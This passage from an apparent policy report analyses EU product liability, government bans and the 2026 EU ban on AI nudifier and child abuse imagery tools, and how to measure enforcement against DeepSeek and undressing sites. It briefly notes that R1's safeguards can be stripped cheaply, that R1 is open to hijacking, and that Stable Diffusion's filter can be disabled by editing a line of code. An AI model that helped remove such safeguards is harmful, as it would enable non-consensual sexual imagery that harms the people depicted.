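Modifying a model can create liability even when the modification is far too small to create duties under the AI Act. The directive treats a person who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially as its manufacturer. Unless other safety rules set a threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The directive sets no minimum amount of computation. A company that uses little computation to strip R1's safeguards and sells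 the result might therefore be liable as a manufacturer without becoming a provider under the AI Act.

The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order the boiler company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the customer needs to show only that a defect was likely. The company can escape liability by proving that the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That would be hard to prove for R1's weakness to hijacking, which CAISI made public in October 2025. The company's liability also does not shrink because an outsider exploited the weakness.

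Many of the mistakes a customer service chatbot makes would still fall outside the directive. It covers death, personal injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent. If the boiler company's chatbot promises a customer a refund and the company refuses to pay, she has to rely on contract law. If the chatbot reveals her address, she can claim compensation under the GDPR.

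### Which countries have adopted the new rules

Each EU member state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026 (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 1 December 2026) reports that Germany's new rules will cover apps, other software and AI systems from 9 December. They will therefore apply to the boiler company if it launches its chatbot on time.

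Austria is going to be late in putting the directive into national law. Consultation on its draft law ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had still not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The delay could affect the Frankfurt company's customers in Vienna, since a consumer injured at home can usually rely on her own country's law. She couldn't enforce the directive directly against a private company. But Austrian courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allowed, and she might have a claim against the Austrian state for any loss the delay caused her.

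### When a cloud provider runs the model

If the boiler company rents computers from a cloud provider and loads R1 itself, the provider normally acts as a processor, handling customers' data on the company's instructions. The provider may not know which model is running. It can close the company's account, but it can't correct the chatbot's answers.

A cloud company that offers R1 as a ready-made service has much more control. It stores the weights and chooses the version, and it can add filters or withdraw the model from all its customers at once. It probably still wouldn't count as R1's provider under the AI Act, because DeepSeek developed the model and supplied it first. But the Product Liability Directive treats a company that puts its own name on a product as the manufacturer, so a cloud company that sells R1 under its own brand could be liable for injuries.

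Data protection authorities can give orders to processors as well as controllers, so one order to a large cloud provider could affect thousands of deployers. Customers could respond by downloading R1 and running it elsewhere, which customers of Claude Fable 5 couldn't do in June. The effort of moving would depend on the model's size.

The choice of cloud provider also affects where customers' data goes. If the servers are in the United States, the company must again comply with the GDPR's transfer rules. If it rents servers in Germany from a Chinese provider, the data may stay in Germany, but the company must consider whether Chinese authorities could demand access to it.

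### Whether government bans cover the app or the weights

Governments can refuse to use DeepSeek themselves. Christakis and Raj list restrictions by the US Defense and Energy Departments, NASA, Congress and several American states. Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark and the Czech Republic introduced similar bans for government devices.

A device ban easily covers an official who opens DeepSeek's app on a work phone. It is less likely to cover a ministry that runs R1 on its own server, unless the wording includes the company's models. Christakis and Raj identify three concerns behind these bans: access by Chinese intelligence services to users' data, security weaknesses, and answers that favour the Chinese government. Running the model on the ministry's own server removes only the first, because CAISI found the other two in the weights. A government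 with those two concerns would have to write a broader ban.

In February 2025, members of both parties in the US Congress proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act. It targeted the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from DeepSeek's owner, High-Flyer. A copy of DeepSeek's R1 model that an agency runs on its own computers doesn't fit that description well.

The Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, addressed the difference more directly in a July 2025 warning about DeepSeek. The warning covers the company's apps, website and programming interface, but appears to exempt open-source models that an organisation runs locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers. Organisations under the Czech cybersecurity law must take such a warning into account in their risk assessments, but it isn't itself a ban. If the boiler company supplied a Czech hospital, it would have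 had more to explain when it used DeepSeek's programming interface than it does now.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees criticized US companies for using Chinese open-weight models. Their report, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as users. The chairs want to bar such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years. This is only a recommendation, but if the government adopted it, a contractor couldn't comply by moving the model to American servers, because the ban would apply to the weights themselves.

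The government could enforce a ban like this by requiring contractors to certify which models they use. A company that filed a false certificate could lose its contract and face heavy damages under the False Claims Act. But even an honest contractor might not know which models its software is built on. Christakis reports that 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were built from Chinese base models, and a derivative may have a new name by the time it reaches a supplier's software. The rule would have to define how far back a contractor must trace a model, and whether a model trained only on a Chinese model's answers counts as Chinese.

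### Whether deployers are the right people to hold liable

The boiler company can reasonably object that it is paying for faults it can't fix. It didn't choose R1's training data, can't afford to retrain the model and doesn't know what problems DeepSeek found before release. DeepSeek could more easily correct the model but is much harder to sue. If small companies bear all the risk, they may abandon open-weight models and buy closed services whose suppliers offer contractual guarantees. Christakis and Raj observe that restricting DeepSeek in Europe may already be making Europe more dependent on American AI.

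But the company can prevent many injuries without changing the weights. It chose R1 despite published test results, connected it to customers' orders, and let it give safety advice without an engineer's approval. It can limit the chatbot's tasks, switch models or buy insurance. It also saves money by automating customer service. If it weren't liable, the poisoned customer would have to seek compensation from DeepSeek in Hangzhou.

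This reply is convincing for dangerous answers and hijacking, which depend heavily on how the company uses the model. It is weaker for unlawful training, because the company cannot use a filter to find out where DeepSeek got its data. European lawmakers contributed to that problem when they exempted developers of ordinary open-source models from giving documentation to the companies that build on them. Requiring commercial developers to supply basic information would do more good than asking every deployer to investigate the same undocumented model.

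Some members of the European Parliament want to move more liability to developers. The Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialists and Greens called for a new law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act doesn't compensate victims, so it can't replace liability rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and the Socialist member Brando Benifei discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to a system.

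The phone charger comparison works less well for downloaded weights. If the charger's manufacturer is in China, the victim can claim against the European importer. The Product Liability Directive applies the same rule to software, but there may be no importer when DeepSeek uploads a model directly to a public site. A new law could make DeepSeek legally liable and still leave the boiler company as the only defendant able to pay.

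### Operators who remain out of reach

A private person who runs R1 at home has almost none of these duties. The GDPR exempts purely household activity, the AI Act's duties for deployers don't apply to personal, non-professional use, and the Product Liability Directive covers only commercial supply. A victim could still sue the person under ordinary civil law, and prosecutors could bring charges if the person committed a crime, but they would first have to find out who the person was.

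Anonymous operators often have legal duties, especially if they charge for access, but delivering an order to them is difficult. An authority can ask the operator's cloud provider, payment company or domain registrar to hand over customer records or to stop serving the operator. If the operator uses their own computer and hides its location, these companies may have no useful records.

Regulators may find it hard to punish companies abroad, even when they can easily identify them. The GDPR applies to these companies if they offer services to people in the EU, and the AI Act can apply if people in the EU use their system's output. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim can sometimes claim against a European representative or distributor, but a company that runs a foreign website may have neither. A company in Singapore that offers Europeans a chatbot based on DeepSeek's R1 could ignore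 an Italian order, as DeepSeek did, and it may not have an app that Apple or Google could remove.

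## Banning a use: undressing apps and child abuse imagery

An authority that can't recall a model's weights can still ban some uses of them. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban began to apply to AI systems that make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. It applies whether the system runs on a closed model or on downloaded weights. Britain, California and San Francisco have acted against the same kinds of tools in other ways.

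### The wording of the EU ban

Websites that turn ordinary photographs into nudes had been spreading for years. The biggest scandal came in early 2026, according to Köver (2026) in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, when people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make countless sexual pictures of others, including children. EU lawmakers then added two practices to the list of those banned by Article 5 of the AI Act.

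The first item in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that produce realistic pictures, video or sound of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The ban doesn't apply if that person has provided "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent".

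Only the person's face, voice or body must be "realistic", so a believable nude of a politician on the moon would count but a cartoon wouldn't. The picture must also reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so an app that puts a colleague in a bikini without her consent falls outside the ban.

The second item covers child sexual abuse material as EU criminal law defines it. The ban has no exception for consent and applies even if the child does not exist. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international association of hotlines that take reports of such material, stresses that the ban still allows some criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems.

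Both items bind providers and deployers. A provider breaks the law by supplying a system intended for such material, or a general system without adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make the material. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for furniture catalogues does not break the law, even if the generator produces a nude by accident.

The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, however, the maximum is the lower of the two (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An undressing site with a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €350,000, so the €35 million figure matters mainly to large companies.

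### General models without adequate safeguards

Supplying a general image generator is illegal only if making the forbidden material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against it.

The regulation's preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and pictures, and letting people report abuse. The safeguards can be imperfect, but they must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The provider must also respond when it learns that people are bypassing them.

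A company that runs its own service can do all of this. OpenAI and Google already block requests to undress people, although Köver notes that users can evade the blocks. A company that put one of the image-editing models from the AI Forensics audit on a website with no filter would have a much weaker defence, because most of those models complied with a plain request, without any technical modification.

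The test is harder to apply when the user has to do some work first. A user could disable Stable Diffusion's original filter for explicit pictures by changing a line or so of code, which hardly seems significant. Training a LoRA takes more effort, but loading one that someone else trained takes very little. The regulation doesn't define "significant", and much of the ban's effect on open models will depend on how authorities interpret it.

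The German research group AlgorithmWatch had warned lawmakers that making open-source developers liable for every misuse would cripple free research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Köver thinks the final rules respect that concern, because anyone who deliberately strips a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the result as a new system. This protects the original developer when others make elaborate alterations, but not if the original safeguards were trivial to remove.

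### Whether the ban covers published weights

Article 5's bans apply to AI systems, and a weights file without a user interface or similar components probably isn't one. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* traces this distinction between models and systems to the Act's preamble. The Act doesn't define "AI model", but inno3's *Open source and AI* infers that the weights are part of the model. On that reading, a person who uploads only a LoRA made for undressing women has not supplied a banned system.

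The preamble to the new ban gives some support to a wider reading. Two of its suggested safeguards, data cleaning and refusal training, work through the weights. Under the preamble, a provider's response to misuse should also take account of how it released the system, "such as open-source releases". Lawmakers clearly meant the ban to cover some open-source products. But an open-source release can be a complete program with buttons and an upload box, so this doesn't prove that they meant to include weights alone.

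Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, illustrates the confusion over whether the ban covers distributing weights. He writes that this isn't obvious, then says that uploading a LoRA made to undress people is illegal. He is more convincing when he notes that the Act's usual exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to practices banned by Article 5. The exemption therefore wouldn't protect a free undressing program, but this doesn't make a weights file a system under the Act.

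In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommended in October that the EU rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models. They evidently didn't think the ban already covered it adequately.

The narrower reading fits the words of Article 5 better. The ban would then cover a demo on Hugging Face that undresses people, and a downloadable program with the weights inside, but probably not the weights by themselves. Alibaba would not breach Article 5 by publishing an image model's weights, but a company that built an unfiltered undressing site on them would.

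Hugging Face is not usually the provider of what its users upload, so storing a banned program wouldn't by itself count as placing it on the market. But the ban makes it easier to send the company a notice under the Digital Services Act, because an undressing demo is now much more clearly illegal content. For a LoRA, the sender would still have to rely on another law, such as the GDPR.

The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Its guidelines can influence national authorities, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

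### The first days of the ban

The AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. The AI Office would therefore usually supervise a chatbot run by the company that developed its model, but a national authority would supervise a small undressing site that uses another company's weights.

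Some countries were not ready to enforce the ban when it took effect. Austria had not named a competent authority, according to Grüne (2026), the country's Green party. Germany has given the job to its Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported on 2 December that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) adds that the one site that appeared to be down came under Estonian law. Authorities may find it easier to influence sites with legal ties to the EU, but nobody has established that the ban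 caused this site to go down.

Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green in the European Parliament, compared the ban to a speed limit without speed cameras. Her criticism was early, since no authority could investigate and fine a company on the ban's first day. But the sites' operators had known since July that the ban was coming.

Mantzarlis and a colleague also uploaded an AI-generated picture of a clothed person to ten sites. None refused it because of its content. Eight began undressing the person without payment, and six delivered a nude for free. These pictures didn't break the new law because they showed nobody real, and a site could claim that it would have recognised a real woman. But the sites' main precaution was a warning or a box for users to tick to confirm they had consent. Ticking the box doesn't show that the person in the photograph consented, and according to the preamble, a service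 intended for nude pictures should reliably collect evidence that they did.

A regulator could settle the matter by testing the sites with photographs that volunteers donate for the purpose. Mantzarlis proposes legal protection for such tests, or full access to how the sites process uploads.

### San Francisco's lawsuit and the case of Clothoff

San Francisco had sued undressing sites two years earlier without relying on a law specific to AI. In August 2024 its city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 sites under California's law on unfair business practices, arguing that they broke existing laws on deepfake pornography and child abuse images. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By mid-2025, ten were offline or no longer available in California, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business.

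The lawsuit shows that a city can close sites when it can identify their operators or put enough pressure on them. It didn't matter which model a site used. But an operator that blocks visitors from California can keep operating elsewhere, and an anonymous one can reopen under another name.

Clothoff, one of the best-known undressing services, has been a harder target. On 3 October 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned it from processing Italian users' data, with immediate effect. MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025) reports that the authority cited high risks to people's rights, especially those of minors. The company behind Clothoff was registered in the British Virgin Islands.

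The Garante had used a similar power against DeepSeek in January. DeepSeek had at least answered the authority and later changed its privacy policy. Clothoff had less reason to cooperate, since the feature the authority objected to was its product.

Clothoff's main domain received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. That was more than twice its monthly average between December 2024 and May 2025. The order evidently didn't cripple the business, but the worldwide figure doesn't measure how many Italians still used it. Clothoff could have lost every Italian visitor and still grown, especially since the earlier average ends four months before the order.

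In the same month, a teenager from New Jersey sued the company in an American court with help from a clinic at Yale Law School. She was 14 when a classmate used Clothoff to make a nude from a picture she had posted on Instagram. Her lawyers believe that people in Belarus run the service, and they had difficulty delivering the court papers. The court could award her damages and order the company to delete her pictures, but to enforce the judgment she would need to find someone who could be made to obey it, or money to seize.

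### Cutting off the companies a service relies on

An undressing service abroad still needs visitors, payments and a working web address, and it often gets them from companies that authorities can reach. On 2 December the European Commission sent questions under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. According to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the Commission asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling violence against women and how they stop people, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. In sending these requests for information, the Commission did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

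The Commission says app stores are often the main way users reach these apps, but the evidence is mixed. In November 2025, Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that helps victims of online abuse, found no apps in Apple's or Google's stores made specifically for creating nudes, though a Google search immediately produced pages comparing undressing websites. Indicator reported around the same time that undressing tools often had apps in both stores. Both findings could be right if some tools are listed there as ordinary photo editors, which would also make them harder for the stores to find.

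Social networks may matter as much. The OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* summarises a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, which found that YouTube and X sent more than 5.7 million users to such tools between December 2025 and March 2026. The Commission's announcement of 2 December lists no questions to either platform.

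Advertising has been hard to suppress. Indicator counted at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 undressing tools on Facebook and Instagram over about two months in autumn 2025. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*, Meta blocks searches for words such as "nudify" and has sued one advertiser. A year later, Mantzarlis still found Meta advertisements for the platform behind one of the largest sites.

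Each supplier can interrupt a different part of the business, but the service usually has some way to respond.

| Supplier | What it can do | How the service can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Payment company | Refuse card payments | Accept cryptocurrency, or charge customers through a company with an innocent name |
| Domain registrar | Suspend the web address | Register another and tell existing customers |
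| Web host or delivery network | Stop storing or delivering the site | Move to a less cooperative company |
| Search engine | Stop showing the site | Rely on advertisements, social networks and comparison pages |
| Advertising platform | Reject advertisements and close the account | Open new accounts |
| App store | Remove the app | Send users to the website |

Payment companies probably have the most power over a service that charges for pictures. If it can't accept cards, it loses income even if visitors can still find it, because many casual customers won't buy cryptocurrency to get a fake nude of a classmate. Pressure from payment companies also made Civitai ban models of real people. This pressure works less well on a service that earns its money from advertising.

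Suspending a domain is quick, but it can leave search results that keep harming the victim. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 members, Google still listed pages from domains that were no longer online, some because authorities had seized them. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to an undressing tool beside a person's name and portrait. The researchers want search engines to drop every result from a seized domain, and they want payment companies, hosts and registrars to be required to check who their customers are.

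California has already created something like that duty. Assembly Bill 621, which the governor signed in October 2025, lets victims and public prosecutors sue companies that knowingly help a deepfake pornography service operate. If a company receives evidence that it is keeping such a service running and doesn't stop within 30 days, the law presumes it is liable. Prosecutors can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 if the company acted with malice.

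The 30-day rule, unlike a law aimed only at the site, gives a payment company or web host a clear reason to act on a complaint. It also spares suppliers from investigating every customer in advance. Some will probably drop a lawful customer to avoid a lawsuit, but the law limits that risk by covering only services whose main purpose is making sexual deepfakes.

The British government also intends to issue guidance on when internet providers should block sites that ignore its rules, according to Digital Watch's *Italy orders Amazon to stop processing sensitive employee data after privacy ruling*.

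Open weights make it easier to rebuild a service after one of these measures. Mantzarlis found that at least two sites sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's family of open-weight models. Alibaba couldn't disconnect a site that ran the weights itself, and a site that lost its account with another company could download the weights and continue.

Someone who already has a suitable image model on a home computer doesn't need any of these suppliers, so there is no payment to refuse, domain to suspend or advertisement to reject. Closing the websites mainly affects people who lack the equipment or skill to run a model themselves, who are probably most of the customers.

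### Making the tool itself illegal

Britain has gone further than the EU by making it a crime to possess some files. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, created an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition of a tool includes electronic information made or adapted to create such images. A LoRA trained for that purpose would fit this definition, even without an interface or any finished images.

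Parliament has since passed the bill, but it is less clear whether the offence is in force yet, because ministers can bring different parts of an act into force on different dates. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, published on 15 October 2026, gives police guidance on separate offences for undressing tools in sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It doesn't cover the child abuse offence, and its title mentions only making and supplying these tools, not possessing them.

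The words "made or adapted" protect people who have ordinary image models. Stable Diffusion can produce illegal pictures, but its developers didn't make it for that purpose, so a person who merely has a copy commits no offence. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had altered the model or built an add-on to make child abuse images. The file's name, the training pictures and the owner's messages could help prove this.

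The EU may soon have comparable criminal rules. INHOPE reports that Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 on a new child abuse directive, which addresses AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce such material. Both institutions still have to adopt it formally, and each country must then write it into its own law. Like Article 5, the agreement refers to systems, so it could raise the same question about weights.

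### Prosecuting someone who runs a model at home

The EU ban probably does not cover someone who makes a nude image of an identifiable person on a home computer without consent, although Alexandersson writes that this directly violates it. Article 5 forbids use only by a "deployer", a term that excludes personal, non-professional users. An authority could argue that abusing another person is not a purely personal matter, but even Alexandersson expects national criminal law to handle most of these cases.

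Criminal law is well suited to child abuse images because many countries punish people for making or possessing them, so prosecutors don't need to show that anyone shared the pictures or find the model's developer. The law on sexual deepfakes of adults has more gaps. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to punish people who make and publish such pictures, but not people who make them and keep them. Britain has gone further by making it an offence to create such pictures without consent.

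Police who obtain the computer may find a good deal of evidence of how its owner used an open-weight model. The weights and any LoRA may still be on the disk, and some popular image programs write the prompt and the model's name into every picture they save. Together with the source photographs, these can show that the owner intended to make a sexual picture of a particular person. Deleting or encrypting the files makes that intent much harder to prove.

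The main difficulty is identifying which computer to search. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of sexual images of children. The investigation began after Instagram reported that he had sent some of them to a 15-year-old boy. Police then found images and evidence of his prompts on his laptop. If he had not sent any, the investigation would probably not have started.

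The case also showed a limit on possession offences. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed a charge of possessing obscene images, because the US Supreme Court has protected private possession of obscene material at home since 1969. That protection doesn't cover sexual images of real children, but the children in these images were invented. The charges of producing the images and sending them to a minor went ahead, and the government appealed against the dismissal.

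### Deterring individuals without banning general models

The likelihood of getting caught generally deters people more than a harsh sentence does. Someone who makes pictures at home and shows them to nobody is unlikely to be caught. The risk is much greater if they pass the pictures around a school, because a victim or classmate may report it. Making it a crime to create the pictures may still discourage teenagers who had thought of undressing apps as a joke, and it gives police a reason to act before a picture spreads. No law of this kind has been in force long enough to show how many people it deters.

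Governments could improve detection by searching private computers or requiring image programs to report their users. Either would expose many innocent people to surveillance, and anyone could remove a reporting function from open-source software. Alexandersson expects cases to come from victims' complaints, shared pictures and searches in other investigations, as in Wisconsin. He doesn't expect authorities to monitor private hard drives.

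Regulators could instead try to keep new image models away from the public, but that would also deprive everyone who would use them lawfully. Even the EU's narrower demand for safeguards restricts lawful use. No filter can verify consent, so a cautious provider will refuse lawful requests along with unlawful ones. Alexandersson fears that companies will block too much to avoid large fines, and that users will move to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad.

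Requiring safeguards is reasonable for a hosted service, which can correct a filter that refuses too much and respond when users get around it. A test of purpose like the British one is easier to justify for downloadable weights, because it lets an authority act against a LoRA built for abuse without deciding whether every general image model is safe enough to publish.

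## Measuring whether enforcement worked

Before judging whether an action worked, an authority has to decide whether it wanted the company to comply or to lose users, because either can happen without the other. DeepSeek probably complied in full without losing any users when it appointed a representative for the Greek authority. A company that ignores an order may still lose users because of the bad publicity.

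### Four results an authority might want

| Result | What would show it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance: the company does what the order requires | An inspection, a test of the service, or records the company hands over | A new privacy policy that doesn't change how the company handles data |
| Less availability: people in the territory have fewer ways to get the model | Repeated attempts to open the site, install the app or download the file from a local connection | A copy under another name |
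| Less use: people in the territory use it less | Active users, visits or prompts, compared with similar places that had no order | Worldwide totals, or downloads treated as users |
| Less harm: fewer people suffer what the law is meant to prevent | Surveys of likely victims, reports to police and hotlines, compensation claims | A rise in reports because a new law encourages victims to come forward |

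Enforcement can make a model less available without reducing its use, or reduce its use without much effect on harm. DeepSeek withdrew its app from the app stores in Italy, but Italians could use the website instead. If a host removes an undressing model, curious visitors may give up while people making pictures of their classmates carry on.

Harm is the most important result to measure and the hardest. Nobody outside the Chinese government can count how often its officials read Europeans' chatbot histories, so a data protection authority may have to treat use of the service as a rough measure of harm. Harm from undressing tools is easier to study because victims often know what happened. An authority could survey pupils about fake nudes every year, so that its figures wouldn't depend on their willingness to go to the police.

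### What the DeepSeek download figure counts

Christakis and Raj concluded that regulators had at least partly held DeepSeek back in the West but had failed "spectacularly" worldwide. Their main evidence for the failure is that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release.

The number comes from CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST. NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on 30 September 2025, rounds it to "nearly 1,000%" since January. It gives no starting number and doesn't specify whether CAISI compared monthly downloads or running totals. This matters because a running total can never fall, however well an order works. DeepSeek also released new models during the period, which gave people more files to download.

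A 960% rise in DeepSeek downloads means 10.6 times as many downloads, which is much easier to achieve from a small base. CryptoRank reports that downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models, which were already popular, rose by 135%. Suppose, for illustration, that DeepSeek started with 1 million downloads and Qwen with 10 million. DeepSeek would have gained 9.6 million and Qwen 13.5 million, even though DeepSeek's percentage is seven times as high. CAISI used a fairer measure in its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, comparing how many downloads each model had one month after its release.

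Downloads are also a poor count of users. A company may download the same file each time it starts a new server, while a hospital may download R1 once and use it to serve thousands of staff. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the adoption of open models, also counts derivatives on Hugging Face, which measures how much people are building on a model but not how many use the results. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* points out that no central source has complete data, because people can run open models on any suitable computer.

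### How Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share

The evidence that enforcement worked in the West comes from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). It describes DeepSeek's adoption in Europe and North America as low, and estimates its market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Microsoft sells a competing chatbot, Copilot, though that alone is no reason to reject its figures.

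The report doesn't explain how Microsoft calculated the shares. For the method behind its estimates of how many people use AI, it cites *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses data that Windows computers send to Microsoft to count the people who visit a list of AI sites, then adjusts for phones and for people without a computer. If the market shares come from the same data, they cover hosted chatbots and leave out R1 running on a hospital's own server.

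The method is weakest in several of the countries that matter here. Misra and colleagues warn that they have limited data for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Their list of sites includes DeepSeek and the chatbots of Baidu and Alibaba, but omits Kimi and Doubao, which were the second and third most visited Chinese services in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026). If Microsoft used the same list to calculate market shares, its 89% share for China is too high.

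In parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to share their data. Misra and colleagues therefore mix a country's figure with the world average, giving the average more weight the fewer people share. If Italians shared data half as often as people elsewhere, the estimate for Italy would give equal weight to the Italian figure and the world average. If Italian use had started at the world average and dropped by 40%, the published figure would drop by only 20%, and an authority that relied on it could miss much of the effect of its order.

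A large market share can also represent few people. Misra and colleagues estimate that 7.6% of working-age Russians use AI, compared with 26.5% of Germans. A 43% share for DeepSeek in Russia would therefore be about 3% of working-age people, while a hypothetical 5% share in Germany would be about 1.3%. Working-age Russians would then be about two and a half times as likely as Germans to use DeepSeek, even though its market share would be more than eight times as large in Russia.

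### Whether enforcement explains the pattern

The download figure can't show that the orders failed, because the orders applied to DeepSeek's chatbot, not its weights. A successful order might increase downloads of R1 if companies stopped using DeepSeek's service and ran the model themselves.

The Garante's order was meant to protect people in Italy, so DeepSeek's growth in Africa or Belarus does not mean that the regulator failed. The worldwide figures do support Christakis and Raj's narrower point that a company can grow very large while treating European markets as optional, so the threat of losing those markets may not make it comply.

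The claim that regulators made DeepSeek less popular in the West needs evidence that it would have been more popular there without them. Wang and Siler-Evans provide the most useful data, which cover visits to 20 American and Chinese chatbot services in 135 countries. The Chinese services' share of visits rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after December 2024, then fell to about 6% by August 2025. Visits to American services kept growing, helped by ChatGPT's new image feature in March 2025. DeepSeek's early surge therefore faded worldwide, so a similar fall in Italy would not by itself be evidence that the Italian order worked.

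The Chinese share rose in every country they tracked, including those whose governments restricted DeepSeek. In the United States it rose from 0.4% in 2024 to 4.4% in 2025. That 1,000% increase is slightly larger than the rise in downloads that Christakis and Raj treat as proof of failure. But these figures don't show whether American restrictions worked, because they don't show what the share would have been without them. Someone could cite the 1,000% increase to argue that the restrictions failed, or the 4.4% share to argue that they worked.

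Western users also had good alternatives. Microsoft reports minimal use of DeepSeek in Israel and South Korea and attributes it to established rivals that already met people's needs. In South Korea, DeepSeek's app had been back in stores since April 2025 with the regulator's knowledge, yet few people seem to have wanted it.

Italy's figures fit the same explanation. According to 9Colonne's *Italians are talking to the web, not searching it*, ChatGPT accounted for 84% of AI-driven web visits there and Copilot for just over 8%. DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude each had a share in the low single digits. Of the three, the Garante had prohibited only DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models were also weaker. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 model in 2026, NIST estimated that the best American models were usually about eight months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

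People often had fewer alternatives where DeepSeek did well. American companies restrict their services in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus. DeepSeek also tended to be more common where it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei (ClickOrlando, *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, 2026). Wang and Siler-Evans found a larger Chinese share in poorer countries, but the correlation with income per person was weak, at −0.25, so income accounts for only about 6% of the variation in that share between countries.

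Regulators may still have reduced DeepSeek's use in Europe. Their warnings gave companies a reason to block it, and Microsoft banned its employees from using it. But the published figures would look much the same whether the orders had a moderate effect or none.

### What a proper comparison would need

To measure the effect of the Italian order, researchers would have to estimate how many Italians would have used DeepSeek without it. The usual method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in usage in Italy with the change over the same weeks in similar countries that had no order.

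Suppose, with invented numbers, that weekly visits from Italy rose from 100,000 before the order to 130,000 afterwards, while visits from comparable countries doubled. Without the order, visits from Italy would probably have doubled too, to 200,000, so the order reduced them by 35%. Someone who looked only at Italy would see the increase and wrongly conclude that the order had failed.

When the Garante acted against ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI cut off access from Italy. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used public records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, following more than 8,000 people in total. Programmers in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50% less likely to release software in the first two working days after the ban, but their release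 rate then recovered.

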